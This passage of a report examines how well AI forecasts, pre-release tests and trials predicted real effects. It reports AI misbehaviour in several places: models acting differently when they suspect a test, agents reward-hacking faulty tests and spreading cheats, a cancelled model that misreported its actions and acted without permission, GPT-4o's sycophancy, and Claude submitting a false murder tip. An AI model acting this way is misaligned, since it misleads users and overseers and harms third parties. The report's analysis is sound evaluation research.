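| Open models | Highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial models by 2025 | **Right** |
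| Automated hacking | Unlikely to be complete by 2025 | **Probably right, but only just.** In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face |
| Highly autonomous agents | One scenario has open-source developers producing them in the late 2020s | **Named, but mistimed.** Leading companies had them by 2026 |
| Models that recognise tests | One scenario has this troubling evaluators as 2030 approaches | **Named, but mistimed.** METR measured it in 2026 |
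| Mathematics | Models will solve "more complex" problems, with no date | **Named, but too vague to score.** Gold-medal standard by July 2025 |
| Shortage of training data | Demand might exceed supply by 2026 and hamper progress | **Wrong so far about the effect.** Progress sped up |
| Emotional attachment to chatbots | Not mentioned | **Missed** |

The papers were good at naming future abilities. In its 2023 paper, GO-Science listed better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy as things future systems would need, and noted that models might learn to tell a test from real use. In November 2026, METR's researchers reported that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because something about the situation looks fake.

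Officials also named many of the ways people would misuse AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks from the 2026 edition of the international report, and the British papers had covered all three. Officials deserve only moderate credit, since the papers describe all three as existing concerns that AI would make worse. They wrote less about how much worse AI would make these problems, or when.

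The forecast about agents is harder to judge. In GO-Science's scenario, people give an agent a task and it pursues the goal at the expense of everything else, even hijacking other people's data and computing power. That is close to what happened at Hugging Face. But in the scenario, open-source developers build these agents after a breakthrough late in the decade, while the big companies concentrate on larger models, so a regulator who took it literally would have been watching the wrong developers.

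The paper was also vague about how models would improve. GO-Science expected the leading companies to focus on scaling their existing systems, using about ten times as much computing power for the next generation. It mentioned in passing that researchers were exploring new training methods to improve reasoning. Those methods proved very important, since capabilities accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The experts' answers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, so almost any outcome would be consistent with them.

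The most revealing omission is that neither paper mentions people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots, or using them during a mental-health crisis. OpenAI's later figures suggested that this was happening to over a million people in a given week. GO-Science did list overreliance on AI, but it meant people handing over control of critical systems. Possible evidence had existed since the 1960s, when people confided in ELIZA, a chatbot that did little more than turn their statements into questions. The experts had only a few months to cover a wide field, and they apparently didn't examine emotional attachment.

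The security paper said that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which on its scale means a probability of at least 95%. That was a sound judgement, but a minister could not have used it to decide which threat to prepare for.

The full version of GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) says repeatedly that its scenarios are not predictions, so GO-Science would object to anyone scoring them as forecasts. GO-Science started with five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and chose two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the ones that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for five that were diverse and interesting. It deliberately left out largely benign futures and new British policies to give policymakers difficult conditions in which to test their plans.

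National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also argues that a forecast does not have to be accurate to succeed. Vanston's *Better Forecasts* adds that the best forecasts often fail to come true because people act on them. Both points are fair, but they make it hard to learn from mistakes. If reality is expected to contain elements of all five scenarios, hardly any outcome can show that GO-Science chose badly. One scenario, "AI Disappoints", already looks doubtful. In it, systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision.

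### From a test score to an effect on society

Forecasters have concentrated on the first of the four links between a model and its consequences, which is what the model can do. This is the easiest link to score because a benchmark produces a number on a known date, and people can't easily dispute that number afterwards.

Even so, a correct forecast of a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful a model is. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. It found a similar gap in a trial where software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Capability forecasts are also becoming harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for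 AI research have become harder to measure as they have grown. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test, its results can no longer be used to check how good a forecast of progress was.

Forecasts of how models behave are rarer. The British papers named several kinds of bad behaviour, including avoiding shutdown and acting differently under test, but gave no rates or dates. A forecast that some models will sometimes misbehave is easy to get right, but for a company deciding what safeguards to build, it matters a lot whether a model does so once in ten tasks or once in ten million.

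Only some forecasts of how people would use AI can be checked. The security paper said criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else, which someone could check with enough police data. It also said that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion" of online content. That forecast is hard to check because the paper did not say what proportion counts as large, and "could" is consistent with almost any result.

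The effects on society are the hardest to forecast and score. GO-Science wrote about rising inequality, public backlash and a polluted internet, mostly without numbers. The tournament's questions about the labour force and software's share of the economy are precise, but recessions, ageing populations and policy changes also affect these measures. A forecaster who correctly predicts that 2% fewer people will be working in 2030 will get full marks whether or not AI caused the drop. Forecasting AI's contribution separately would require an agreed way to measure it, which often does not exist even after the event.

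There is therefore good evidence that people can forecast AI's abilities better than chance, though with large errors, and very little evidence on whether they can forecast its social effects. Few people have made checkable forecasts of social effects, so the lack of scores doesn't show that nobody can foresee them. People who regard AI as a normal technology would add that social effects arrive slowly, which may leave more time to notice them, but this helps only if somebody is measuring them.

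### AI systems as forecasters

AI might make up for some of these weaknesses. A language model can read thousands of documents before answering, produce a new forecast every day and cost far less than a panel of experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to test how well AI models forecast events. Its questions are about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

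In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By then, models had passed the median member of the public. Extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so it would not be surprising if they were now about as good as superforecasters, or better.

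With competent AI forecasters, a government that can afford only one expert survey a year could ask the same questions every day, and a small company could get a forecast before each release. Models could also turn vague warnings in old reports into precise questions, which is work that people find tedious.

But ForecastBench draws its questions from prediction markets and from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics. These subjects have long records, and simple rules also forecast them well. Models have no such record to draw on for the effect of a new kind of chatbot on friendship. Superforecasters were the less accurate group on the four AI milestones in the tournament, so matching their accuracy would not guarantee good forecasts about AI. Because AI also speeds up discovery, forecasters may have to become more accurate just to see as far ahead as before.

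### Questions that nobody asked

Every score in this area covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. The tournament's 38 settled questions were about bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and progress in AI, so a participant could have answered them all perfectly without considering how chatbots might affect the people who talk to them.

The settled questions are an unrepresentative sample of the 172, because requiring an answer by 2025 favours quick developments over slow ones. Organisers also have to prefer questions with clear answers, or participants will argue about the results. Both practices are sensible, but they steer forecasters away from gradual, disputed effects such as loneliness or a loss of skill at work.

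Researchers could roughly measure this gap by asking people who had not seen the old forecasts to list the 20 most important effects of AI in a given year, then checking how many had been the subject of a precise question beforehand. If eight had, even perfect forecasters would have covered only 40% of the list. To cover the other twelve, somebody would have had to ask different questions, or run an experiment to find out which questions were worth asking.

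## Experiments and tests before release

A company that releases a model because it passed its tests is predicting that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests. That prediction can be wrong if the tests produced too little data or differed too much from how people later used the model.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester runs n tests and the model fails none of them. Call the model's true failure rate p. If every test has the same chance p of producing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

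(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the statisticians' rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of 3/n on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

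Whether 300,000 failures are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate that many clumsy translations, but not that many sets of usable instructions for making a poison.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn at random from real use. Often they aren't independent, because people who write tests produce many variations on the same idea, or ask a language model to do it for them. If 10,000 prompts are reworded versions of 50 basic questions, and the model's response depends almost entirely on the basic question, the tester has in effect run 50 tests. The bound is then about 6% instead of 0.03%, which allows 60 million failures in a billion uses.

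Drawing tests from real use is harder still, because there is no real use before release. Sometimes it is better to test only the kind of use that could cause the failure. Suppose a failure happens only when someone tries to misuse the model, which is one use in 1,000. If all 10,000 tests were realistic attempts at misuse and none produced the failure, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to attempts. A billion uses would include a million attempts, so the bound falls from 300,000 failures to 300. But this works only if the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who may be more patient or have better ideas.

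Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether the model failed each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from the same tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a particular request produces the unwanted output the request's "elicitation probability". A tester can often calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the output to appear.

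Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds, then roughly

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−d)

where A and d are positive constants. The tester estimates both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extends the curve to larger numbers of requests. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate how high a river will rise in the worst year of a century.

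The pattern is easier to see with the probability written as 10^(−k), because each tenfold increase in requests then shrinks k by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of requests | k | Elicitation probability of the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
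| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The tester in this example has very probably never seen the model fail. Yet the forecast is that one of 100,000 requests will make the model fail about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on four of Anthropic's models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000. Some misses were much larger, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all requests instead of only the extreme ones, was off by a factor of about 250.

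The simpler method also gave an underestimate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. That difference matters more than the average error, because an underestimate may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

They also had some success forecasting misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a business might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Where no misaligned answer had dominated in the test, which is where developers most need help, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. This gain is modest, and a model may behave differently when it can act than when it chooses between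 two written options.

A deployment can also be dangerous even if each individual request is unlikely to cause harm. If users make 500,000 requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, because generating billions of requests to check forecasts for larger deployments would cost too much. They expect the method to work at a factor of 100,000, such as from 10,000 tests to a billion uses, which is plausible but unchecked. They also drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same pool of requests. In real use, attackers adjust their requests to the model, and customers use it in new settings as it becomes more capable. A tester also has to specify the unwanted output before calculating its probability, so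 the method can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a small number of uses of a model to many uses of the same model, but companies would also like to extrapolate from today's model to the next one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), by Anthropic researchers, was an early and influential explanation of why this is difficult. Scaling laws make a model's average performance predictable, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. The paper compares this with the weather, where a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than the temperature on one day.

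Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example of a sudden jump in ability is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of such sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Testing only the small versions would have suggested that models of this kind can't add. The researchers found a similar jump on MMLU, the benchmark of academic questions. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

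In 2023 the Stanford researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of this suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. If q rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, the share of correct sums goes from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%, which matches the GPT-3 results. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, most of the jumps they examined turned into gradual improvement.

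A developer who knows which ability to watch can track partial credit on small models, and may see the ability coming well before any model has it. For users, the change is still abrupt, because an accountant can't use sums with only 43% of the digits right, and a criminal can't use a program that almost breaks into a bank. The average isn't guaranteed to change smoothly either, as METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 showed.

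Partial credit also doesn't help with abilities that nobody is tracking. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give these models any input, so areas of competence may go unnoticed until somebody asks about them. The video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon manipulated it into discussing any topic. Testing only its fantasy storytelling would have missed nearly everything else it could do.

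### Agents that can see each other's work

Tests of a single agent can also mislead when customers run many agents that build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models to examine how this affects cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

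When agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A tester who knew only the 7% figure would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat, with a 69% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.93¹⁶). Both numbers assume that the agents act independently. If one agent's cheating passes the check and the others can see it, nearly all of them may cheat too.

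Small differences in wording also mattered. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% of those working alone cheated. Among agents in teams that weren't told this, 6% cheated, also with nothing in the record. A customer could easily add such a sentence to the instructions, thinking it merely described the procedure.

Detecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can learn the method from any cheat they see, even a rejected one. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

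Group tests also have limits as forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a result for one company's model may not hold for another's. Results also varied between problems. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody yet knows how often cheating would spread in a business that runs agents for other work.

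Still, any developer could have run these experiments before releasing a model, because they required only existing models and some programming problems. A company that finds cheating spreading among its customers' agents in 2027 could not reasonably call it unforeseeable.

### Trials with people

Whether a model helps people depends partly on the people, so some researchers have tested the two together. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR that is unusual because it collected forecasts first. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use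 AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were as follows:

| Who estimated, and when | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 76 |
| Machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Economists | 61 |
| Developers, after the study | 80 |
| **Measured** | **119** |

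The experts and the developers all predicted that AI would save time, but the developers took longer with it. The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', even though the experts had a detailed description of the trial and an incentive to be accurate. After doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. Becker and colleagues' estimate has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end is a slowdown.

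Earlier experiments had instead found that AI sped developers up. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task for which the models had probably seen many examples in training. That experiment may well have been sound, but it was a bad predictor of how AI would affect experts working on a million lines of code they knew very well.

The slowdown was measured with models from early 2025. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants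 said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

METR's other methods give larger but less certain estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. Their median answers were that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how much people had overestimated the effect before. METR also analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times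 as fast as they would have without AI, and treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Neither study covers the much stronger models of late 2026.

A careful experiment was out of date within about a year, and by then the tool was so popular that METR struggled to find people willing to go without it. When a product spreads this fast, researchers may have only a short time to run a fair comparison.

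The other large trial was about the possibility that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Companies and governments worry about this because leading models outperform experts on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

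In the laboratory study, four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done on a computer from about 5% to over 17%. Someone forecasting the laboratory results from the computer results would have expected a large effect that did not appear.

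However, so few people in either group finished that Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. Their results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, and more of them grew cells successfully (69%, against 55% of those without AI). For those models and beginners, the trial is therefore decent evidence against a tenfold increase, but not against a doubling.

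The transcripts help explain the gap. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and the choice of materials wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it was helping. The developers in METR's study also misjudged how much AI was helping them, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how useful AI is.

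In both trials, good results on written or artificial tasks led people to expect more than the models delivered in realistic work. In Vaid's experiments, the models behaved much worse under realistic conditions than testing them alone would have suggested. A company therefore can't correct for the difference between tests and use by always expecting a bit less, or a bit more, than it measured.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

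Tests before release sometimes change what a company does. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release in September. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on work, but it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

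OpenAI was in a good position to foresee this problem. It was looking for known faults that were presumably common enough to show up in tests of ordinary size, and it could compare the new model with the previous one. Suppose the old model misreports its actions in 2% of tasks and the new one in 4%. If each model did 1,000 tasks, a tester would expect about 20 failures from the old model and 40 from the new one, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The tester only needs to know that the new model is likely to be worse in real use too, not how often either model will fail there.

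Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. If this trade-off holds, a company that trains a model to be more persistent should expect it to overstep its instructions more often, and can test for that specifically.

Nobody can check whether OpenAI's forecast was right, because the public never used the model. Its faults might have caused customers serious trouble or only annoyance. Successful tests will often leave no record of what would have happened without them, while failures become public, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's tests missed. Counting known surprises therefore makes testing look less useful than it is.

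### What tests can predict at each link

Tests are most reliable at showing that a model can do something. A model that fails a test may still succeed for a user with better tools or more patience, so failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Yet safety decisions often depend on the claim that a model cannot do something. Even if that claim is true of one model, it may not hold for the next, because abilities can jump between models, as they did with addition.

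A company can expect to find common behavioural faults, especially if it compares a new model with the old one. Using Jones and colleagues' method, it can also estimate how often some faults too rare to appear in testing will occur. But the estimate holds only for conditions like those of the test. A shared record of accepted work, or one extra sentence of instructions, can change the rate of cheating by a factor of seven or more.

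Trials can show how much a model helps specific people with specific tasks, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. Trials also can't show who will use a model or what they will use it for, because the researchers make those choices for the participants. METR's follow-up ran into problems when developers began making these choices themselves.

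A trial that correctly measures a model's effect on individuals can still be misleading about its effect on society. Suppose a company lets 100 job applicants write their letters with its new model, and they get twice as many interviews as 100 applicants without it. If every applicant used the model, the total number of interviews would not double, because employers would have the same number of jobs to fill, and no applicant would gain an advantage. Employers might then stop reading letters and rely on personal contacts, which would leave applicants without contacts worse off. The company could think of that possibility by talking to a few recruiters, but could measure it only in a job market where most applicants already use the model.

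## What companies and researchers learned only after release

Once people are using a model, its developer can compare what they do with what the developer expected. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment relies on this comparison. OpenAI has written several times since 2019 about what surprised it, and Anthropic disclosed some of its own surprises in October 2026.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The company added that there might be others it couldn't yet anticipate.

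OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model nine months after the announcement, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam, but OpenAI had found no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown, however, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately, so OpenAI would have missed most misuse, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. It also predicted that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably.

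OpenAI could observe much more of how people used GPT-3, because it kept the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it from June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a state or political group spreads misleading content. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse and had expected the rest to be less common.

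OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 to produce long misleading texts like those written by hand in earlier influence operations, so it limited how much the model could write at once. A pilot study then showed that the limits made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI had foreseen it but ranked it too low, as Edison did with music. Racist role-play doesn't really fit any of the four items, because the person who asks for it may not want to deceive or reach anyone else. The misuse OpenAI caught may also differ from the misuse that occurred, because someone who generates pill advertisements all day is easy to spot, while people running an influence operation try hard to look like ordinary customers.

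OpenAI's 2019 announcement also listed good uses, including "more capable dialogue agents". But the company expected little when it released one, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT just turned one* (Teo) recounts that OpenAI's leaders called it a "low-key research preview". In his launch announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo" but thought that language interfaces would be "a big deal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that none of the staff had been "that enamored" of it.

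Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, the highest guess was 100,000, but a million people came within five days. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the company later missed its goal of reaching a billion users early in 2026, as competition slowed its growth. Companies often set ambitious goals, so missing one doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's forecast was wrong.

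A company that misjudges how many people will use its product will also misjudge how much harm it may do. OpenAI later estimated a rate of acute mental-health crises equivalent to 0.07% of users each week. At that rate, 70 people would be in crisis each week among 100,000 users, 700 among a million and 700,000 among a billion. A company could plausibly plan for staff to look into 70 cases a week, but not 700,000.

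### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts within days, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

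The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, users' saved memories and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

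An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. One change that cuts this weight to 70% leaves the frank answer ahead, by 7.1 to 6.9. But two such changes together cut it to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, so training then makes the model more flattering.

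OpenAI's standard pre-release tests of the combined model covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health. No test that could affect the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

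OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But the test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just started using those ratings as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well.

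The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, though staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because users had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

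The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The company corrected the model within a week but could not undo what people had done on the model's advice.

OpenAI had also underestimated how much people would use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus. Flattery matters much more in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It blocked a release in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

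### A habit that passed from model to model

OpenAI took much longer to explain why its GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern back to at least November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation of these complaints. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

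After GPT-5.4 made ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins more obvious, OpenAI investigated it again. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The cause was a training reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

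The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI then reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. It dropped the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried that model in OpenAI's coding agent, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them.

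A company can find a habit like the goblins earlier, without having predicted it, by comparing how often a new model and its predecessor use each word on the same requests. If it checks 50,000 words and flags differences that chance alone would produce once in 1,000 comparisons, about 50 words would be false alarms, and a person could read the whole list in a few minutes. "Goblin" would probably have been on it. A tendency to flatter or deceive is much harder to catch this way because it has no single word to count, but it could spread by the same route, from a reward for one personality to the whole model and then to its successor.

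### Actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In the best-known case, an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for the public to send information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form with a claim to have seen someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description of the killer.

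*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Forms are so common on websites that a process visiting random pages was bound to encounter them. Anthropic could have found this gap before the test by looking at the first hundred pages and considering what the model might do on each.

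Anthropic was also slow to notice the tip. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model sent it on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police learned of it nine days after that, on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets such information. The police department's safeguards had limited the harm before Anthropic knew about it.

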